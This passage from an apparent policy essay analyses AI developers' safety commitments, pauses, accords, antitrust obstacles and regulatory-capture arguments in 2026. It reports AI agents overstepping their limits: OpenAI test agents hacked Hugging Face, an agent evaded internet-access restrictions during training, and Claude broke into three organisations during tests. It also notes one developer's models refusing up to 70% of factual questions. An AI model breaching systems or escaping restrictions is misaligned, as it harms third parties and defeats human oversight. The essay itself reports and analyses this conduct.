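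Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old pledge had an escape clause in a footnote. The clause at first covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version of the policy onwards it let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have required a pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. But it still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund also warn that other companies may copy the weaker pledge without the extra reporting.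 Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were harsher, writing that shifting pledges had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The most important difference between the two companies' rules may be how developers act when none of them knows how careful the others are. Under OpenAI's clause, a developer starts with strict safeguards and may loosen them after a rival has released something dangerous. Under Anthropic's, it starts with more modest safeguards and tightens them once it has strong evidence about its rivals. In an assurance game, two developers following OpenAI's rule would both stay safe until one of them released something dangerous, while two following Anthropic's could both wait indefinitely for proof that the other was safe.

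### Following one's own policy

Anthropic's old policy probably did lead the company to take some demanding precautions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of the new version, stresses how much effort Anthropic put into the safeguards that the old policy required for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. He works for Anthropic, so he is not an independent source, but a company that cared only about appearances could have chosen easier requirements.

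It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its safety commitments, as a dispute over an OpenAI release shows. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required these protections only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that this model had not been shown to do so. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after reportedly operating on their own for days.

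The July incident involved different models, so it does not prove that OpenAI broke its rules in February. But OpenAI had written the condition, interpreted it and decided whether its own model met it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

### What developers have shared

Developers have also shared work that their rivals can use. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. In 2023, it announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, partly paid for by philanthropists. That amount is useful to academics but tiny compared with the billions that companies spend on computing. In March 2025, Forum members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Because the agreement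 covers only members, a developer outside the Forum may not learn of a weakness that its own models share.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models refused far fewer but gave more false answers.

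Because the two companies tested the models directly, the exercise is better evidence of how the models behave than a score based on documents. It also gave each company's main rival a chance to embarrass it. However, the models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a launch. Letting a rival test a model before release would be a much larger concession, since the company would have to reveal an unfinished product and might then have to postpone it.

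A developer can publish safety methods that are valuable to rivals without losing much of its lead. Anthropic has described the classifiers it uses to block dangerous requests, and in 2025 it released Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave. Publishing such work also gives a developer a reputation that helps it recruit researchers. Storing model weights securely brings less prestige and may slow down the developer's own staff.

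Incident disclosures are riskier for the company that makes them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Other developers could learn from OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face attack, but Hugging Face had made the break-in public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Reporting near misses that nobody outside the company would have noticed would be a better test of a developer's willingness to share.

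Holding back a valuable model is the biggest sacrifice a developer can make for cooperation on safety. Several developers paused some work in 2026, but mostly because of problems with their own models rather than to keep a promise to rivals.

### The White House accord and the Paris call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

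Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent auditor should each check that these controls work and report to an independent committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later turn into law.

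Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 commitments had no mechanism for checking compliance. An outside auditor could fill part of that gap, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the new accord establishes neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could pass their audits after very different tests. If the results go only to a company's own board, its rivals will not know whether they can trust it.

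The Paris call followed on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists its signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, the heads of ten companies, and four civil society organisations. They promised to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to accept responsibility and accountability, and to develop information sharing and early warning systems.

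Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers also committed to disclosing known risks and providing ways to shut models down, and that a public directory would include non-sensitive test results. The French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. It also gave the number of companies as seven, not ten, perhaps because others signed later. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but neither country is among the six signatories.

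The table shows which developers have signed the four main sets of commitments.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
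| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Alibaba and DeepSeek signed a set of Chinese industry commitments in December 2024. The Paris call is still open to new signatories, so the last column may change.

How much it matters that some developers did not sign depends on the public good in question. If the signatories in Paris publish useful test results, Google and DeepSeek can free ride by learning from them without publishing their own, but the results are no less useful to everyone else. The security of model weights is a weakest-link good, meaning it depends on the least careful developer, so one careless non-signatory can undo the signatories' work.

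## The 2026 attempts to slow frontier development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By the next day there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories included senior executives such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

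According to CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), the letter's signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This was less than some headlines suggested, since an employee could sign the letter while believing that nobody needed to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it thought AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to slow it down.

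Signing required little and bound nobody, but it showed the staff of each company how many people at rival companies shared their concern. That is useful to people who will cooperate only if others do.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused some training by then. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

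In a broader pause in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was not released, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of what had stopped inside the company.

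OpenAI also had strong private reasons to stop. A company that has just lost control of its agents risks lawsuits, new laws and lost customers if it happens again. The pauses protected other people too, but they are weak evidence that a developer will slow down for the public's benefit when nothing has gone wrong.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. A month later, it said it had responded by halting outside cybersecurity evaluations and pausing some riskier training for several weeks.

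### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to help build its own successors and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

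Amodei also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work. His case for a slowdown therefore depends on developers doing that work, because waiting alone would not reduce the risk.

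His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

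Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which make the other two steps easier to verify but do not slow development themselves. The offer to limit progress was conditional, and Amodei did not specify what rate of progress would be too fast.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, while the American and Chinese governments were hostile.

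Musk's version differs from Amodei's in that companies could keep advancing internally and only delay releases. Each could then build a lead that its rivals cannot see. In the hidden-progress model described earlier, a long delay between an advance and its discovery can destroy pacing at moderate levels of hazard. Withholding releases would still protect the public from misuse, but it would do little about agents that escape during training or testing, as OpenAI's did.

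The evaluators have had real but limited access. The research organisation METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and then estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the critical blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, concludes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators all the access an employee would have, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect. Even so, METR published a finding that strengthens the case for outside control, and a company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to invite such a finding.

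### A standards body without the government

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a common standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The companies used the self-regulator for US brokers as their model.

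*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the standards authority but then planned to set it up themselves. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) cites people familiar with the plan, who said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

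The proposed Standards Authority could give the three companies a common body to compare their tests and precautions, which they now lack. It is unclear what the authority could do about a member that broke the rules or a developer that never joined. Without government backing, its strongest penalty may be expulsion, which would hurt a company whose customers care about membership but would not stop it from training models.

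### OpenAI's proposed limits

More than three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a version of pacing in which developers might collectively limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year. Such a limit requires a measure of capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November 2026.

His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the model gave the token that actually came next probability *pᵢ*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

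*L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ*

Lower scores are better. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.70 means about 50%.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores that Pachocki disclosed:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
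| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4, which could reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities, which OpenAI cannot yet identify |

Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a milestone in their ability to monitor AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes out while it works. He expects current methods to become less reliable. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could help produce a wave of advances in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

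Perplexity is attractive because it tracks how good a model is, however the developer made it. A limit on computing power would miss the growing share of progress that comes from using computers more efficiently, as a METR employee pointed out in a comment that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit on perplexity would still apply if AI did most of the research.

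But the measure has serious gaps, several of which Pachocki listed himself. Mint's *Explained* reports that letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that, in OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older, because almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

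Comparing companies is also difficult. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage. One divides it into 100 tokens and scores 0.76 per token, for a total of 76. If the other divides it into 120 tokens, the same total gives about 0.63 per token, which is below the range where OpenAI expects new abilities. Developers could correct for this by measuring the score per character, but they would also need to test the same text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures come from tests on its internal code, which outsiders cannot see and which its own models may predict more easily than a rival's would because it is more familiar to them.

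OpenAI published the figures unilaterally and to its own disadvantage, since they help competitors see where it stands. It offered the limit only conditionally. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed.

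In its 30 November statement, OpenAI added that there should be evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, even if it is perfectly aligned with human values, but the company again named no threshold. It complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, which closely matches the assurance problem. Publishing its own scores is a sensible first step, though rivals learn more from them about OpenAI's progress than about its precautions.

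### Anthropic's six weeks

A few hours before that statement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no security incident or specific concern had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

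This makes the delay better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. Much of this work protects Anthropic's own property as well as the public.

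Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right that progress has roughly doubled in speed, six weeks in late 2026 equals about twelve weeks of progress at the previous year's rate, or 8 to 18 weeks across METR's range. The progress lost is probably less than that. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the delay.

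Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety work during that time. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Like a conditional cooperator, Anthropic is willing to wait a short time alone and much longer if its rivals must do the same.

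The delay and the 14-day rule are both hard to check. As Tech Trenches observes, nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and the essay does not say that anyone will check which research used the new model. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research rather than capability research, which is partly a matter of judgement.

However, there is some independent evidence of the delay. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did move the date. The prospectus cannot show how much safer the delay will make the next model.

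### What a coordinated pause would require

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. The developers would then analyse the danger, take precautions, and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds.

This differs from ordinary caution because the pause is shared. Without a shared pause, a developer that reports a dangerous result gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, so it has a reason not to look hard for dangerous results. If all the developers stop, it loses less by reporting what it finds.

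The events of 2026 contained several parts of this scheme, but nobody joined them together.

| Step in 2026 | What kind of step it was | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Statement | That people had signed |
| OpenAI's pauses, July–September | Unilateral cost | The withheld release, but little of the internal work |
| Outside evaluators, from September | Unilateral cost, first to Anthropic and then to OpenAI | Whatever the evaluators could see and publish |
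| Amodei's limits on progress, September | Conditional offer | Nothing yet, as no limit existed |
| Standards Authority, September | Plan for a voluntary body | Little before its launch |
| OpenAI's perplexity scores, November | Unilateral cost | Not the scores, which use private data |
| OpenAI's common limits, November | Conditional offer | Nothing yet, as no limit existed |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Unilateral cost | The prospectus, but not the training schedule |

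None of these steps was a binding agreement. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack, but that did not oblige anyone else to stop, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume. Anthropic's November delay was not prompted by a failed test, so rivals had nothing specific to respond to.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire a single auditor whose findings would bind them all, or be required by law to pause. The pauses of 2026 resemble the voluntary version. The Standards Authority might become the auditor if its members gave it the power to stop them. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would be the legal version, letting regulators block the training or release of models that reached certain thresholds without adequate safeguards.

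### The antitrust problem

Alaga and Schuett warned that competition law could be an obstacle to their scheme. If three developers planned to release better models in March but agreed to wait until June, their customers would have to use older models for three more months, and no developer would need to cut its prices to compete with a better product. The agreement would look much like one between three oil companies to pump less oil.

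Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. It finds that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. One of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, was written mainly to help companies do research together, so it is of limited help to companies that agree to do less research.

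A safety motive may not be enough to justify an agreement that limits competition. In 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and the engineers could not substitute their own view that it was dangerous in their case. A developer arguing that a race is unsafe would face a similar objection.

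The defence is stronger for other kinds of safety cooperation. If developers share research, report incidents or use the same tests, each can still choose its own prices and pace, and a court can weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. A developer may also slow down on its own, and rivals may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all. Anthropic's delay and most of the public statements of 2026 fall into these legally safer categories.

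Judging by the game models, developers need to be able to promise "I will slow down if you do," but that is also the promise most likely to count as an illegal agreement. Antitrust law allows a developer to be careful regardless of what its competitors do, but that is when it is most exposed to a careless competitor.

Consumers brought an antitrust suit in September 2026, so the risk was no longer hypothetical. A complaint does not prove a violation, but private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can generally recover three times their losses. Even a weak case can make a company's lawyers more cautious about meeting with rivals.

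Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to let frontier developers discuss joint limits on their pace. The companies disagree about whether they need one, perhaps partly because they have different agreements in mind. Amodei himself distinguished setting standards from coordinating pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" without waiting for new laws, though he thought some forms of coordination on pace would need government support. A Standards Authority that wrote common tests would be fairly safe under antitrust law, but much less so if it told its members when they could train their next models.

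### Did rivals take advantage?

A developer that slows down alone has reason to worry that others will overtake it. The releases of autumn 2026 might seem to support this worry. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called for slower progress and two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broader pause. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November, when Anthropic would otherwise have been starting its next pretraining run.

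But models like these take months to prepare. Anthropic must have been close to releasing Opus 5.5 before OpenAI paused, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon before Amodei announced the delay. Google could have read about the delay in Anthropic's prospectus in late October, but that would have left only about three weeks to react. Showing that either company exploited a rival's restraint would require evidence that the company brought forward a release or started extra training because of that restraint.

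Single-day market share figures would not settle the question either, since a launch, an outage or a free offer can move them. A six-week delay in pretraining would affect customers only months later, when the next model arrived late or was weaker than a rival's. The cost of Anthropic's delay therefore cannot yet be seen in its sales.

No developer visibly held back a product because a rival had paused. Anthropic itself released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Developers' restraint that autumn applied mainly to future models, and most of the products that were earning money stayed on the market.

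One larger sacrifice is on record. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. This is his own estimate, and outsiders cannot know how long the lead would have lasted.

### Why the companies did it

The companies attribute their restraint to concern about risk. Critics have offered several other explanations, which predict somewhat different behaviour.

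One explanation is that a slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. This explanation fits the September proposal better than the November delay, because a slowdown by every company would help preserve the leader's position, while a delay by Anthropic alone weakens it.

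Saving money is another possible motive. Pretraining is the most expensive stage of building a model, and computers that aren't being used for it can serve paying customers. But a delay only postpones most of the expense, and Anthropic had raised $81 billion from investors eleven days earlier. It may have been short of computing power even if it was not short of cash. Records of how it used its computers during the delay would help settle this, but the company has not released any.

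Many critics point to Anthropic's stock-market listing as evidence that it invented the delay for publicity. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and they rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. However, Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking a major index had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. The prospectus also weakens the critics' theory, because Anthropic had listed the delay there as a risk to investors while trying to sell them shares. A desire for publicity better explains why Amodei gave the delay so much prominence after the sale.

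Strict rules might also protect established companies from new competitors. A developer with billions of dollars can more easily pay for evaluators and audits, and wait 60 days, than a small one trying to catch up. But according to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress in October was much weaker than the law Amodei described in November. Under the bill, the government could have asked a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, a step Amodei opposed in his essay. Anthropic would not have promoted that bill if it had wanted to burden its rivals as heavily as possible, or if it had already wanted everything in the essay and thought Congress might pass it.

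These motives can coexist, and a precaution can be useful even if the company profits from it. Motives matter more for predicting what happens when safety and profit conflict. The new start date for Anthropic's pretraining is a small test, because Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the safety work is not ready. If Anthropic waited longer while its rivals kept training, it would be harder to argue that the delay was commercially motivated. If it starts on time, outsiders will have little way of knowing whether it finished the work or simply waited as long as was commercially viable.

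## What AI and political leaders have said, and how it was received

Between 2023 and 2026, some leaders of frontier developers asked for strict rules, then warned against them, then returned to asking for caution. This history affected how others received their calls for pacing in September 2026.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. Musk did not, but in March he had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

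| | 2023 | 2024–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | License powerful models (May) | Requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" (May 2025) | Competition does not justify recklessness (September) |
| Amodei | Test models before release (July) | Democracies should build a lead over their adversaries (October 2024) | Slow down, with government help (September) |
| Musk | Pause for six months (March) | Would want to see advanced AI even if it turned out badly (July 2025) | "Dario is right" (September) |
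| Vance | – | Worrying about safety will not win the AI future (February 2025) | Regulate "smartly" while competing with China (September) |
| Trump | – | AI may be the most dangerous thing there is (February 2024) | The danger is a "hoax" (September) |

### The reasons they gave

Altman's position changed the most. In his 2023 Senate testimony, he proposed an agency to license large models and set tests they must pass before release, according to a New York Times report quoted in Econlib's *Beware calls for AI regulation*. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval would threaten America's lead. In September 2026, he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. In that statement, he asked for the government's help with international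 coordination but did not ask for licences, so he had not fully returned to his 2023 position.

In July 2024, more than three months before Trump's election, Altman described AI in the *Washington Post* as a contest between democratic and authoritarian governments. The election therefore does not fully explain his shift.

Amodei explains his own changes more fully in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking abilities, ended this uncertainty. He now wants outside testing for the most powerful models, and he wants the government to be able to block dangerous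 ones, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Amodei had already recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to the Senate in July 2023, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports, and he was already comparing AI models to cars and aeroplanes. He therefore asked for tougher rules first, settled for transparency when few politicians wanted more, and then returned to his original request, rather than starting with transparency and moving to tougher rules as evidence arrived. He partly acknowledges this in the essay, where he writes that the weaker policies "felt like all that was possible".

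Musk's conduct changed more than his warnings about AI did. In July 2023, four months after signing the pause letter, he announced his own AI company, xAI. He later said he could either watch the technology develop or take part, and preferred to take part.

American officials moved in the opposite direction. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government in October 2023, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. When Trump called AI dangerous in 2024, he mainly meant faked videos, so his later "hoax" charge concerned a different danger. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that large companies asking for safety rules might be trying to protect themselves from competitors. He was still suspicious in September 2026, when he said he felt a "bit weird" about companies "begging the government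 to regulate them", according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026).

### The reaction in September 2026

Trump at first responded mildly to Amodei's essay. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that "we can put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. On 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later, he signed the White House accord with six of the companies.

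House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a more conventional reason for refusing to legislate quickly, arguing that the United States would "lose the race to China". He wanted companies to lead on safety instead.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they needed nobody's permission, and accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also thought they had selfish reasons for caution, because a serious cyberattack could expose them to huge liability claims and customers dislike unpredictable models.

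Sacks was right that either company could slow down alone, and both had already done so to some extent. But he also told them to agree with each other not to build superintelligence, and antitrust law may forbid that kind of agreement. Five days after his post, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company over an alleged agreement to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Statements that leaders make in public to reassure rivals may therefore be used as evidence against their companies.

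Trump and Sacks also disagreed about what the companies stood to gain. According to Business Standard, Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought the regulation would protect them from competitors. Both could be right about different rules, but a single rule is unlikely to both bankrupt the companies that support it and help them form a cartel.

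Chinese state media objected to the prospect of rules drafted without China. Amodei's plan was open to this objection because it left authoritarian countries until the last step. In an October 2024 essay, he had also urged democracies to use AI to gain military superiority and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation. Chinese officials who remember that essay could reasonably suspect that a slowdown was meant to preserve an American lead. Talk of beating China may have helped developers get officials in Washington to listen, but it also made joint restraint harder for them to propose later.

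### The charge of regulatory capture

Many commentators accused the companies of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. They disagreed about the remedy.

Some critics on the right distrusted the proposed rules themselves. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that big business had no need to capture the regulations because it had created them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) pointed out that an audit is a fixed cost. An audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.04% of a company's revenue if it earns $50 billion, but 40% if it earns $50 million. Amodei's proposal would apply only to models above a certain level of computing power, so it would exempt most small companies but not one trying to reach the frontier. Townhall added that Amodei's September essay did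 not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more the more harm its products did.

Other critics wanted stronger rules but did not want the companies to design them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to say no regulation was needed. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei comparing outside evaluators to bank supervisors, because supervisors work only when the government can impose serious penalties.

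Alexander disputes the claim that AI companies invented the danger. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. He also argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. In February 2015, for example, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

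This is good evidence that the concern is genuine, but a sincere executive can still prefer the rules that suit his company. The economic theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" describes alliances between people who support a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because they can then sell alcohol illegally without competition. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that campaigners can make lawmakers focus on potential harms, and that industry lobbyists can then shape the resulting rules to their advantage.

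Regulatory capture can also mean too little regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, and the experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Industry money has gone to both sides. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety, as Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reports. A rival group backed by investors and OpenAI's president had already announced more than $100 million in 2025 to oppose strict AI laws. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies can also block rules they dislike by calling them regulatory capture.

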